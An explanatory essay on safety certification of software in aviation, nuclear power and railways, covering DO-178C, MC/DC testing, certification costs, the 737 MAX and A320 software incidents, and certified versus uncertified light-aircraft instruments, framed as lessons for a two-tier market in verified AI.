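# Certified and commodity software in aviation, nuclear power and railways, and what their coexistence implies for verified AI

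## How software is certified for safety, and what makes a market two-tier

In safety certification, a software maker shows a regulator, before a program goes into service, that the program's failures are very unlikely to hurt anyone. Aviation, nuclear power and railways all have such a process. Most other software is sold or given away without one, and the company that wrote it repairs it when customers complain.

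An airliner carries both certified and commodity software. The certified software turns the pilot's stick movements into movements of the control surfaces, and the commodity software plays films on the seat-back screens. They come from different markets because everyone on board may die if the flight-control software freezes, while a frozen film player only interrupts a passenger's film.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, recognizes this difference in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which lists passenger entertainment among the conveniences whose failure should have no effect on safety. The installer has to prove that a film player, working or broken, cannot start a fire, give anyone a shock or disturb the systems needed for safety, but does not have to prove that the player works. A fairly simple inspection of the installation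 is usually enough. Europe's regulator, EASA, takes a similar approach in *AMC 20-19 Passenger Service and In-Flight Entertainment (IFE) Systems* (2020), which calls for a power supply separate from the one that feeds essential systems and a switch that lets the crew cut off the player. The same guidance allows off-the-shelf equipment that was not designed for aircraft, though the installer may have to strengthen it so that it does not break loose.

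The light treatment applies only to the entertainment function, even when the same equipment does other things. If the seat-back screens also show the safety briefing, EASA expects that part of the system to meet the safety objectives of a briefing. If only a complicated mechanism keeps the entertainment system separate from the rest of the aircraft, the FAA may want a formal analysis or a different design.

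### From hazard to evidence

Certification follows much the same steps in all three industries. Engineers first identify hazards, the circumstances that could lead to harm. For flight controls, they ask what would happen if the function were lost, or if the control surfaces moved when nobody had moved the stick. Then they grade the severity of the effect. The FAA's lowest grade covers failures with no effect on safety. A minor failure slightly increases the crew's workload, a major one significantly reduces safety margins and may injure people, and a hazardous one may kill a small number of occupants or overload the pilots so much that they can't be relied on. A catastrophic failure kills two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft.

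The grade determines how rare the failure must be. On the FAA's scale, a major failure should happen no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours (10⁻⁵ per hour), a hazardous one no more than once in ten million (10⁻⁷), and a catastrophic one no more than once in a billion (10⁻⁹). No single fault may cause a catastrophe, even if its calculated probability is low enough. These numbers are partly a social choice. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines safety as risk below a tolerable level, which engineers, companies, regulators and the public must settle among themselves.

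The grade also determines the assurance level, which is how rigorously the maker must develop and check the software. Aviation has five levels. The trade magazine Aerospace Testing International gives an example of each: flight controls at level A, braking at B, flight management at C, maintenance recorders at D and in-flight entertainment at E. The industry standard DO-178C specifies what the maker must produce at each level.

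*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) divides what the evidence must establish into four tasks. The maker must show that the requirements, if met, would keep the system safe in its real surroundings; that the detailed specification captures those requirements; that the program meets the specification; and that anything else in the program, such as the unused parts of a software library, does no harm. Many industries collect this evidence in a safety case, a structured argument from the evidence to the claim that the system is safe enough.

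Someone other than the maker then judges it. The review covers more than the arithmetic, because the FAA treats meeting the numerical guidelines as some evidence of compliance, but not necessarily enough. High-assurance software is software that can go through such a review because its makers have built and checked it in a way that gives outsiders strong evidence that it behaves safely.

The three industries grade software on different scales. The nuclear and railway figures below come from *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) and reflect the requirements of that time.

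| | Grades | An example of critical software | How engineers count failures | A published figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Levels A (strictest) to E | Flight controls | Per flight hour | 10⁻⁹ for each catastrophic failure condition |
| Nuclear power | Safety-critical software as a class (British guidance) | Emergency reactor shutdown | Per demand | 10⁻⁴, the best that an analyst may assume |
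| Railways | Safety integrity levels (SIL) 4 (strictest) to 1 | Automatic train protection | Per hour | 10⁻¹² for a processor on urban trains |

The nuclear figure is much less lax than it looks next to the others, because a flight-control computer works continuously, while a shutdown system acts only when something else has already gone wrong. If a reactor needed its shutdown system once a year, and the system failed once in 10,000 demands, an unprotected event would happen about once in 10,000 years, or roughly 10⁻⁸ per hour.

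### Why testing cannot support the strictest targets

The obvious way to show that software fails less than once in a billion hours is to run it and count the failures. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that the billion-hour figure comes from a goal of less than one accident in ten million hours for all of an aircraft's systems together. A large aircraft has perhaps 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, so each is allowed a hundredth of that rate. The requirement is demanding but not absurd. Littlewood and Strigini note that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about one chance in ten of suffering such a failure in any one critical system, and each aircraft has many.

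Software fails when an input triggers a fault that was there from the start, not because it wears out. Those inputs arrive more or less at random, so engineers can treat the failures as random too. If failures occur at a constant average rate of λ per hour, the chance of running for t hours without one is e^(−λt), and the average wait for a failure is 1/λ. For λ = 10⁻⁹, that wait is a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. A tester who wants 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is no worse than 10⁻⁹ needs a failure-free run about three times as long, some 340,000 years, because e⁻³ is about 0.05.

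In 1993 two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, published a figure ten times larger, 1.14 million years, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their figure is larger because their target was one failure in a billion ten-hour missions rather than one in a billion hours.

Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by a different argument. By their analysis, an observer who had no prior opinion of a program and has watched it run for t₀ hours without a failure should give it a t₀ / (t₀ + t) chance of surviving a further t hours. After a thousand failure-free hours, the program therefore has an even chance of surviving another thousand, and about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving another billion. An observer who starts with a favourable opinion can justify more confidence. But to get even odds of a million failure-free hours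 from a test of only a thousand, the observer must more or less have believed the program would last that long before the test began.

Butler and Finelli considered the main ways around this. Testing ten copies at once would cut the 114,000 years to about 11,400, and testing a thousand would cut it to 114. But complete flight-control systems are expensive, and the two thought testers could rarely afford more than ten. Running the tests faster than real time helps little, since a flight-control program handles ten or more inputs a second on a computer with little capacity to spare.

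Another approach is to track how the failure rate falls as programmers remove bugs, then extrapolate. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from six experimental programs. Even on the generous assumption that the trend continued until the failure rate was low enough, finding the last bug that had to be removed would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years of testing, depending on the program.

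The most interesting attempt borrows from hardware by having three teams write the program separately, then running all three versions and taking a majority vote. If each version fails once in a million executions, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together only about three times in a trillion (3 × 10⁻¹²). But Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would allow. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are hard, so programmers who have never met will make mistakes on the same ones. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault disables several redundant channels together. On Littlewood and Strigini's reading of the experiments, diverse versions do improve reliability, but by much less than multiplying the failure rates suggests.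 Measuring the improvement would again require the billion hours of testing.

The limit applies only to the strictest targets. For a shutdown system that may fail once in 10,000 demands, about 30,000 simulated demands without a failure would give 95 per cent confidence, and running that many is feasible. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that the tests must still be a fair sample of real conditions and that there must be a reliable way to tell right answers from wrong ones, both of which are hard to arrange. A regulator can also lower the target for software. The British guidelines behind the nuclear figure in the table forbade anyone to assume a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ for safety-critical software, so a plant that needed more protection had to get it from separate equipment.

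In aviation, the billion-hour figure applies to failure conditions of the aircraft, but the avionics software standard does not turn it into a number for software errors. According to the passage that Littlewood and Strigini reproduce, none of the methods examined for estimating how likely errors were to remain after checking was trustworthy enough for certification. Regulators assess the development process and the design instead because, according to the FAA's current guidance, the states of a complex system either cannot all be listed or are too numerous to test. The maker therefore follows a disciplined process intended to keep errors out, with stricter requirements for software whose failure would be more severe.

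Littlewood and Strigini were sceptical that a method's past successes say much about its next project. If a method has succeeded on all n past projects, and we know nothing else about it, the chance that it succeeds on the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten still leave a one-in-twelve chance of failure. They thought combining a good record with a long test would help, but not dramatically.

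Bloomfield and Rushby are more hopeful, partly because they try to justify only a limited period of operation at a time. If examining the design leaves assessors 95 per cent confident that the software contains no faults, then n hours without failure support an expectation of another 10n, compared with n for an observer who knows nothing about the design. A new aircraft type might fly only 100,000 hours in its first year. Ten thousand hours of testing would cover that, which would take about fourteen months on a single copy, and each year's safe flying then supports the claim for the next. They concede to a critic, Philip Koopman, that the earliest passengers face more risk, but hold that the risk is acceptable throughout. The weak point is surely the 95 per cent, which is a judgement about the quality of the design work that no test can supply, and this is why the outside reviewer matters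 so much.

The accident record partly supports the optimists. The National Academies put the fatality risk of commercial jets in 2022 at 0.11 per million flights, so a person who took one flight every day would expect to wait about 25,000 years for a fatal accident. In 2025 Strigini himself described scheduled air transport as remarkably safe, but he also recalled Littlewood's old question of how a requirement of 10⁻⁹ had turned into a claimed fact. The record reflects the whole system, including trained pilots, maintenance and the investigation of every incident, so we cannot use it to measure what software certification contributed on its own.

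### Two markets side by side

Commodity software is software that a company sells or gives away for general use without safety certification. In a two-tier market, suppliers sell certified and commodity software side by side, under different rules and at different prices, and one seldom replaces the other.

One thing that makes a market two-tier is a rule that compels some buyers to choose certified software. Such a rule may still leave the method of certification open. Under EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, a manufacturer may propose an alternative to DO-178C, provided that it gives an equivalent level of software safety and EASA approves it. The manufacturer must still supply evidence of safety. Buyers who choose certified software out of habit or because a contract requires it are under no such rule, and this distinction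 matters when assessing the effects of certification.

A price gap is the second mark of a two-tier market, and the easiest to misread. Certified software may cost more because the evidence is expensive to produce, because few customers share the development bill, or because the buyer's installed equipment works with only one supplier's products. These causes can easily occur together. Littlewood and Strigini observed that some spacecraft flew with old, slow computers, and attributed this to both the small market and the slowness of certification. Comparing list prices would not separate the two causes.

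The last feature of a two-tier market is that buyers seldom substitute one tier for the other. An airline cannot use the film player's software to run the control surfaces, however cheap it gets, and film-player makers have no reason to pay for flight-control evidence. Commodity products can still enter the certified tier, though, without becoming high-assurance software themselves. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that engineers worked out years ago how to use commercial components, and even software of uncertain origin, inside critical systems by surrounding them with simpler parts they could trust.

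One proposal for artificial intelligence would create a two-tier market deliberately. Verified AI means an AI system whose outputs or behaviour carry a checkable guarantee, relative to a stated model of the world and a stated specification. Under the proposal, called confinement here, governments would require verified AI in designated critical uses and leave all other AI to the open market. Whether anyone can supply verified AI is an open question, and Bloomfield and Rushby call the existing proposals for "guaranteed safe AI" speculative. If someone can, the history of aviation, nuclear power and railways, which have had a comparable division for decades, can show what a compulsory tier costs, who stays in business to serve it, and whether its methods ever reach buyers whom no rule compels. It can also show how much depends on where the regulator draws the line. The film player is exempt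 from the strict rules because an engineer can show that its failures do not spread beyond the seat back, and confinement would need some comparable assurance about the AI it leaves unregulated.

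## Airliner flight software under DO-178C

Makers of airliner software have followed versions of one standard since the early 1980s. RTCA, an American body that writes technical standards for aviation, convened a committee on airborne software in 1980. This led to DO-178 in 1982 and a revision in 1985, and a committee formed in 1989 then wrote DO-178B (Kornecki, 2007, *Software Development Tools for Safety-Critical, Real-Time Systems Handbook*). The industry used DO-178B from 1992 until DO-178C replaced it about twenty years later.

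DO-178C, the latest revision, was deliberately modest. According to Pothon (2012), in *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B*, the industry thought DO-178B already struck a sensible balance between effort and confidence, so the committee tried to modernize it "without raising the bar". It put guidance on newer techniques into separate supplements for model-based development, object-oriented programming and formal methods. Cyrille Comar, who helped write DO-178C and runs the European arm of the toolmaker AdaCore, told the trade magazine Avionics, for its article *DO-178C*, that new programmes can no longer use DO-178B. EASA, however, lets a company keep its DO-178B process for new projects if the process has no known deficiencies and has already produced certified software at the same level or a stricter one, which gives firms already in the market a real advantage.

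DO-178C sets objectives and mostly leaves the methods to the company. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools, counts 71 objectives at level A, 69 at B, 62 at C, 26 at D and none at E. Moving from level D to C therefore adds 36 objectives, while moving from B to A adds only two. By Rapita's count, 33 of the objectives at level A and 5 at level D require independence, meaning that the person who checks a piece of work cannot be the person who did it.

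### One requirement, from plan to approval

Take a simplified rule for an airliner's ground spoilers, the panels that rise from the wings after touchdown so that the aircraft's weight settles onto its wheels and the brakes can bite. If they rose at the wrong moment the aircraft could crash, so suppose the safety assessment puts their software at level A. (Some equipment for light aircraft has a cheaper route to approval, but an airliner's flight controls do not.)

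The company starts by giving the regulator a plan that states the software's level, the methods and tools the engineers will use, and how they will show that they met each objective. Rapita Systems' *Efficient verification through the DO-178C life cycle* places the first formal milestone at this stage, before anyone has written code.

Engineers then write the high-level requirement, which describes what the software must do. Here, it must extend the spoilers only when the pilot has armed them and the wheels are either carrying the aircraft's weight or spinning faster than a set speed. From this they write low-level requirements, detailed enough for a programmer to work from directly. These specify the inputs, the speed threshold and what happens if a sensor stops responding. Some details, such as how to smooth a noisy wheel-speed signal, don't come from any high-level requirement. The standard's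 term for these is derived requirements, and they need their own tests.

The code for the rule might be a single line. Written loosely, it is "extend = armed and (weight on wheels or wheels spinning)".

Traceability means that a reviewer can find the code and tests for any requirement, and the requirement that any piece of code serves. Code without a requirement is suspicious because it might do something nobody intended. Traceability depends on people being able to say what each part of a program is for, which is one reason it suits neural networks badly.

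Testers work from the requirements, not the code. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains that someone who writes tests by reading the code will tend to assume that whatever the code does is correct, and will never notice a requirement that the programmer forgot. The tests must include both normal and abnormal inputs. They must cover every high-level requirement at levels A to D, and every low-level requirement at levels A to C.

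Once the tests pass, a tool measures which parts of the code they exercised. If a branch never ran, the engineers must find out why. The cause may be a missing test, a missing requirement, or code that should not be there. The engineers cannot write a test just to make the branch run, because every test must come from a requirement.

The company checks the software throughout development because, according to Hayhurst and colleagues, "testing in" quality at the end is impractical. It then sends the regulator a summary of what it did, and the regulator, or an engineer it has delegated, decides whether the evidence is good enough. The regulator approves the software only as part of a particular aircraft or engine. Kornecki quotes official guidance that the authority does not approve software as a stand-alone product, so a company that wants to use the same spoiler program on another aircraft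 has to apply again, though it can reuse much of the old evidence.

### The level A coverage rule

The standard has three rules about how thoroughly the tests must exercise the code. At levels A to C, they must run every statement. At levels A and B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. Only level A requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which means the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

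The spoiler rule has the form "A and (B or C)". Three conditions can combine in eight ways, but four tests are enough.

| Test | A: armed | B: weight on wheels | C: wheels spinning | Do the spoilers extend? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, and the outcome changes, so A matters. Tests 1 and 3 do the same for B, and tests 3 and 4 for C.

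The weaker rules would leave more mistakes undetected. Test 1 alone runs the statement. Tests 1 and 2 together produce both outcomes of the decision, which would satisfy level B, but they would pass even if the programmer had forgotten about spinning wheels, a mistake that test 4 catches.

MC/DC can also miss errors. If the programmer misplaces the brackets and writes "(A and B) or C", all four tests still give the right answers, and they also satisfy MC/DC for the faulty code. But the spoilers would now extend whenever the wheels spin fast enough, armed or not, including during every take-off run. A test with the spoilers not armed, no weight on the wheels and the wheels spinning would expose the error. If it replaced test 2, the four tests would still satisfy MC/DC for the correct code. MC/DC measures how thorough the tests are, but it does not ensure that the tester considers situations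 such as take-off.

The great advantage of MC/DC is that it requires far fewer tests than trying every combination of inputs. A decision with n inputs needs at least n + 1 tests under MC/DC, against 2ⁿ for every combination. With 36 inputs, MC/DC needs at least 37 tests, while testing every combination would take about 69 billion, or some 22 years at a hundred tests a second. Hayhurst and colleagues reproduce a count of the logical expressions in five pieces of level A equipment from 1995, and two of the roughly 20,000 expressions had 36 conditions or more.

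But more than four-fifths of those expressions had only one condition, and for these MC/DC requires nothing beyond the level B rule. Yet Hayhurst and Veerhusen, in *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, report a survey in which many developers thought MC/DC difficult and its cost exorbitant. They attribute some of the difficulty to how little had been written about it.

### What the process costs

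Good cost figures are scarce, and many come from companies with something to sell. The most detailed set is in *Cost of highly safety critical software* (Koopman, 2018), which took it from a report on flight-critical radios on the website of Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organization. The file name dates the report to January 2009. Solcept, a consultancy that has compared several cost estimates, credits what appears to be the same report to Rockwell Collins, an American avionics maker.

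The report gives how many lines of code one person completes in a day, counting the time spent on all planning, checking and documentation. The last column below applies those rates to a 100,000-line program, assuming 220 working days a year.

| Level | Objectives | What the tests must cover in the code | Lines per person per day | Person-years for 100,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | Statements, decisions and the effect of each condition | 3–12 | 38–152 |
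| B | 69 | Statements and decisions | 8–20 | 23–57 |
| C | 62 | Statements | 15–40 | 11–30 |
| D | 26 | No rule | 25–64 | 7–18 |

By these figures, level A software takes five to eight times the effort of level D software. Koopman notes that the report labels the figures "industry experience" and also contains less pessimistic models. Solcept thinks the increases in effort from one level to the next are probably too large.

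The table does not show how much effort certification itself adds, because that would require figures for the same program written without it. Koopman estimates from his own experience that a good team can write up to 16 lines per person per day of solid embedded software that is important but not life-critical. A program of 100,000 lines would then take at least 28 person-years. Level A software takes between a third more effort than that and five times as much. But by the same comparison, certified level D software takes less effort than Koopman's uncertified software, and certification surely doesn't make programmers faster. Lines per day must therefore depend heavily on what the program does and how careful the team already was.

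Vance Hilderman, whose company AFuzion sells training in DO-178C, thinks the cost premium for following the standard is small. In *DO-178C Costs Versus Benefits*, he says that level D software costs only 15 per cent more than consumer or financial software of medium quality, level C costs another 35 per cent more than level D, and level A costs barely more than level B. He also says that DO-178C raises initial costs by 25 to 40 per cent overall, which does not quite fit, since his figures for each level put level C about 55 per cent above the ordinary software.

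Much of the disagreement may come from different assumptions about what a company already does. Hilderman assumes that an ordinary company already plans, reviews and tests in a disciplined way, and he describes level D as almost entirely normal good practice. Such a company has already paid for much of the process, while one that writes code first and documents it later has not. Hilderman also claims that products developed under DO-178 have 80 to 90 per cent fewer returns, but he gives no data to separate the effect of the standard from the effect of the companies that use it.

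Avionics quotes Real-Time Innovations, a software vendor, as saying that certified code can cost around $100 a line. At that price, 100,000 lines would cost $10 million, or between about $66,000 and $264,000 for each of the person-years in the level A row. Those are believable annual costs for an engineer, so the estimate is compatible with the 2009 figures. However, the vendor sells ready-certified components, so it has a strong incentive to make writing your own sound expensive.

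Not all certification costs come from DO-178C. Aviation Week's *What Is The Certification Tipping Point?* reports that Rockwell Collins had for the first time spent more on certification than on product development, and attributes this to the hurdles to approval in several countries and the increasing integration of cockpits. A lighter software standard would not reduce the multi-country hurdles.

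### Shared computers and bought-in parts

Rebecca Morrison of RTCA told Avionics that one of the biggest expenses is retesting everything after a change. If a company can show that a change to one program cannot affect the others, it only has to retest the program it changed.

Partitioning keeps programs that share a computer from interfering with one another. It usually follows ARINC 653, an industry specification for avionics operating systems. Each program gets its own area of memory, and the processor blocks any attempt to write outside it. Each also gets fixed slots in a repeating timetable. If a program has 20 milliseconds in every 100 and gets stuck in a loop, the operating system stops it at the end of its slot and the next program starts on time. Programs exchange data only through channels that engineers set up in advance.

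A level C maintenance program can run beside a level A flight-control program without meeting level A itself, provided an operating system keeps them apart. That operating system must meet the level of the most critical program it protects. Pothon points out that DO-178B required breaches of the partition between programs to be "prevented or isolated", and that DO-178C dropped "or isolated" because it implied that a breach might be acceptable.

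Such an operating system is expensive to certify but does much the same job on every aircraft, so specialist companies sell one with the certification evidence included. If the evidence costs $10 million, twenty aircraft programmes sharing it would pay $500,000 each. The regulator still approves the software afresh on each aircraft, but Kornecki notes that the FAA has separate guidance to encourage the reuse of components. Companies sell other kinds of certified software this way too. Avionics describes a ready-certified graphics driver that Airbus's defence business used in a system that helps pilots land in poor visibility. The certified tier therefore has off-the-shelf products, though they have few customers.

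Aviation buys too few processors to pay for its own designs. The A320 family has about 11,300 aircraft, according to Reporter.gr's *Συναγερμός στην παγκόσμια αεροπλοΐα*, a Greek news report on the family's recall in November 2025. Even with several computers in each aircraft, that is a tiny order for a chip manufacturer. Avionics companies therefore mostly buy processors designed for other industries and add safeguards, such as duplicate computers that check each other. They seldom see how the chips work internally. Modern multicore chips are harder to make safe, because programs on different cores compete for the same memory and can slow each other down in ways that are difficult to predict.

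Hilderman recalls that companies once moved functions from software into hardware to avoid certifying them, because DO-178B did not cover hardware. The industry now applies a companion standard, DO-254, to complex electronics.

### Formal methods inside the certified tier

Tests only sample what a program can do. A formal proof is a mathematical demonstration, usually checked by machine, that a program or a model of it meets a written specification for every permitted input. DO-333, the formal methods supplement, sets out how a company can use proofs in place of some reviews and tests. A proof doesn't run the code, so DO-333 has its own version of the coverage rules, under which the company must show that the requirements are complete and that the program contains nothing beyond them. The company must still run some tests on the real computer, because a proof about the code can't detect hardware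 faults such as a badly wired circuit board.

Before the supplement came out, Airbus used a tool called Caveat on the A380 to prove that small pieces of code met their low-level requirements, and dropped the corresponding tests. It also uses static analysis, which examines a program without running it. One of its static analysis tools, Astrée, was developed by a group of French researchers and checks for errors such as division by zero or numbers too large for the computer to store.

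Astrée tracks the range of values that a variable might take. Suppose a program divides by x − 5 and Astrée has established that x lies between 0 and 4. Then x − 5 lies between −5 and −1, so this division can never be by zero. If Astrée can establish only that x lies between 0 and 10, it raises an alarm, even if x never equals 5. Too many false alarms would make the tool useless, so the researchers tuned it to the style of Airbus's flight-control code. In 2003 it proved that the A340's primary flight-control program, about 132,000 lines long, contained no errors of the kinds it looks for. Such a proof rules out certain kinds of software crash, but it can't show that the spoilers extend at the right time.

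The machine code that the aircraft runs can also differ from the code that people write. The compiler, the program that translates one into the other, may add instructions or contain mistakes of its own. Hayhurst and colleagues cite an estimate that tests which run every statement of the written code might run 75 per cent or less of the machine code. At level A, the company has to check any machine code that it cannot trace back to the written code. One traditional answer is to switch off the compiler's optimizations, which keeps the machine code easy to trace but makes it slower.

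CompCert, a compiler that Xavier Leroy and colleagues developed in France, closes most of this gap with a machine-checked proof that the machine code behaves as the source program specifies. Researchers at the University of Utah tested a range of compilers with random programs and found errors in all of them, but CompCert's were only in parts that the proof did not cover. Engineers from Airbus and academic colleagues tried CompCert on flight-control software around 2011, and it produced faster code than the unoptimized translation they compared it with.

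Even so, proved tools have not become standard, and Kornecki explains part of the reason. A company can ask the regulator to qualify a tool so that engineers don't have to check its output separately. But qualification takes a great deal of work and applies to only one project, and the process already requires engineers to check the output of each step. Checking the output is usually cheaper, so few companies pay for qualification, and many unqualified tools have been used on certified projects. Pothon says that the revision committee also found the old qualification rules needlessly hard to apply and wrote a new document, DO-330, to replace them. So even when a rule demands strong evidence, a method that produces stronger evidence spreads slowly if regulators already accept something else.

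### The Boeing 737 MAX

The steps described so far all start from the requirements, and DO-178C relies on a separate safety assessment of the whole aircraft to establish that those requirements are safe. The 737 MAX had unsafe requirements. Its engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing compensated with a function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

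That sensor gave false readings on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control, and 346 people died in the two crashes.

The MCAS software met its requirements, and the mistake was in the safety assessment. News reports usually blame the software, and TRT World's *Airbus races to restore fleet after record recall over software flaw* mentions "a software design error". Boeing had graded an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as a major failure, not a catastrophic one, because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognize and counteract it. That grade allowed MCAS to rely on a single sensor. The US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), found in 2019 that Boeing had not tested this assumption against the other warnings that a faulty sensor sets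 off in the cockpit. During development, Boeing had also let MCAS move the tail much further than first planned.

No coverage rule could have found this, because the tests come from the requirements, and a program that correctly implements a dangerous requirement will pass them all. In Bloomfield and Rushby's terms, Boeing failed at the first of their four tasks, showing that the requirements would keep the system safe in its real surroundings. The fix was to write new requirements, and the version the FAA approved in 2020 compares both sensors and activates MCAS only once per event.

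### The A320 recall of November 2025

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down while cruising in smooth air at 35,000 feet. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, reprinted in *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026), the aircraft lost about 100 feet and 22 of the 124 people on board suffered minor injuries. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French investigation agency BEA, adds that the pitch-down probably began while control was passing from one elevator and aileron computer (ELAC) to another, and that the autopilot corrected it after four or five seconds.

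Four weeks later, on 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. Engineers have long known that radiation can flip individual bits in a computer's memory, and Pothon lists this among the topics that DO-178C added. The reason one version of a program should be more vulnerable than another is less obvious. A contributor to the safety engineers' mailing-list discussion *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?* suggested that a decision in the new version might depend on data that a flipped bit could upset more easily than in earlier versions.

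That explanation is speculative, and even the official one is provisional. The NTSB's account lists Airbus's concern about the ELAC software's design only as a possible contributing factor, and NTSB Reports (2025), an unofficial database of the board's records, describes the investigation as ongoing. According to Reporter.gr, Thales, which makes the computer, said that the computer met Airbus's specification and that Thales was not responsible for the software in question.

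On the day of Airbus's announcement, EASA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2025-0268-E* (2025) warned that an uncommanded elevator movement could, in the worst case, overstress the aircraft's structure. It required airlines to replace or modify every affected ELAC before the aircraft's next flight, but allowed up to three flights without passengers to reach a repair base. EASA skipped the usual full consultation, and the FAA issued its own emergency directive the same day. Aviation Week's *EASA Orders Immediate Airbus A320 Flight Control Software Changes* (2025) reported that about 6,000 aircraft were affected.

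The fix was quick because nobody had to write new software. The directive ordered airlines to go back from version L104 to its predecessor, L103+, which had already been certified. On most aircraft, a mechanic brought a data loader into the cockpit and copied the old version across by cable. Industry sources quoted in Dawn's *Airbus recalls A320s after flight-control incident* (2025) expected this to be enough for about two-thirds of the affected jets. The others, generally older, seemed to need new computers. Early estimates put their number at 1,000, but industry sources told TRT World that it had since come down.

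By the following Monday, 1 December, most airlines were returning to normal. JetBlue expected to have 137 of its 150 affected aircraft ready, although the Colombian airline Avianca had stopped taking bookings until 8 December.

The weekend also exposed weaknesses in tracking and loading software. TRT World's sources said that Airbus did not know at any given moment which aircraft were running which version, because airlines' reports reach it late. Its first alert therefore omitted the serial numbers of the affected jets, and airlines spent the first day working out which jets to ground. At least one large airline did not have enough data loaders. Certification had ensured that an approved older version existed and had given regulators the power to ground any aircraft without it, but it had not given anyone an up-to-date record of the version on each aircraft.

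The return to the earlier version was temporary. In July 2026, EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) replaced the emergency order, this time after a two-week public consultation. Airlines still may not reinstall L104 on the affected aircraft, but they may now fit any later ELAC that Airbus approves for them.

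## Small-aircraft instruments sold with and without certification

Light aircraft are a rare case in which similar equipment is sold both with and without certification. An American private pilot may fly a factory-built aeroplane with an FAA-certified design, such as the Cessna 172, or an amateur-built one, usually made from a kit, which the FAA classes as experimental. Both fly in the same airspace and need much the same instruments, but a Cessna owner must install ones that the FAA has approved. According to *Avionics Academy*, a column in Plane & Pilot magazine, amateur-built aircraft need approved equipment for only a few items, such as the transponder, which identifies the aircraft to air traffic control.

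The traditional approval is a technical standard order (TSO), in which the FAA sets the minimum performance for one type of equipment. *Cheaper, safer, better*, an article from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), explains that a TSO was fairly simple to obtain when instruments were mechanical, because the maker only had to show that the finished instrument performed as specified. Once instruments contained software, the maker also had to follow DO-178, which has dozens of objectives for writing and checking code.

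### What certification adds to the cost

In 2017 Bill Stone, a senior business development manager at the avionics maker Garmin, gave AOPA rough estimates of development costs. A product might cost a couple of million dollars to develop under the standards of ASTM, an international standards body. With a TSO, it might cost $8–10 million for aircraft under 6,000 pounds and $20 million for the whole small-aircraft category, which includes aeroplanes with up to 19 passenger seats. Stone said nobody would be able to perceive any difference in the more expensive product's performance.

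Stone represented Garmin, which wanted cheaper approvals, and he gave round numbers rather than financial accounts. But expensive approvals protect a large company like Garmin from smaller rivals, so its interests were mixed.

The effect on price depends on how many units share the cost.

| Route | Total cost | Cost per unit if 1,000 sell | Cost per unit if 10,000 sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASTM standards | $2 million | $2,000 | $200 |
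| TSO, aircraft under 6,000 pounds | $8–10 million | $8,000–10,000 | $800–1,000 |
| TSO, whole small-aircraft category | $20 million | $20,000 | $2,000 |

For the lighter aircraft, a TSO therefore adds $6,000–8,000 to each unit if the maker sells 1,000, but only $600–800 if it sells 10,000. (Stone may have meant that the TSO costs come on top of the $2 million, which would make the premium larger still.)

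Selling 10,000 units is hard because few new aircraft are built. Kenny (2020), in *The Accident Record of Technologically Advanced Aircraft*, counted 20,767 piston aircraft built by seven leading manufacturers between 1996 and 2010, or about 1,400 a year shared among all instrument makers. To sell in large numbers, a company has to persuade owners of older aircraft to replace their existing instruments, and many of those aircraft aren't worth much.

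### How the Dynon D10A and the Garmin G5 reached factory-built aircraft

When a pilot cannot see the horizon, the attitude indicator shows whether the wings are level and the nose is up or down. In many older aircraft, it contains a gyroscope spun by air that a vacuum pump draws in. Electronic replacements existed, but the FAA required a separate standby instrument alongside them because early electronic displays had raised doubts about their reliability.

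The FAA's *Replacement of Vacuum Driven Attitude Indicators* (2015) removed that obstacle for aircraft under 6,000 pounds. An owner could replace the old indicator directly if the new one had its own standby battery and the pilot could still fly on the remaining instruments if the new indicator failed. The FAA expected most replacements to count as minor changes to the aircraft.

In April 2016, the FAA approved an uncertified display, Dynon's EFIS-D10A, for use in certified aircraft. Dynon, which had sold its displays mainly for amateur-built and light-sport aircraft, and the Experimental Aircraft Association (EAA) had sought the approval together through a supplemental type certificate (STC), by which the FAA approves a change to a certified aircraft model. According to EAA (2016), the FAA required neither a TSO nor a parts manufacturer approval (PMA), its usual permission to produce parts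 for certified aircraft. AIN's *EAA Gets STC for ASTM'd Dynon EFIS in Certified Aircraft* (2016) called the EFIS-D10A the first avionics product to enter certified aircraft in this way without a TSO.

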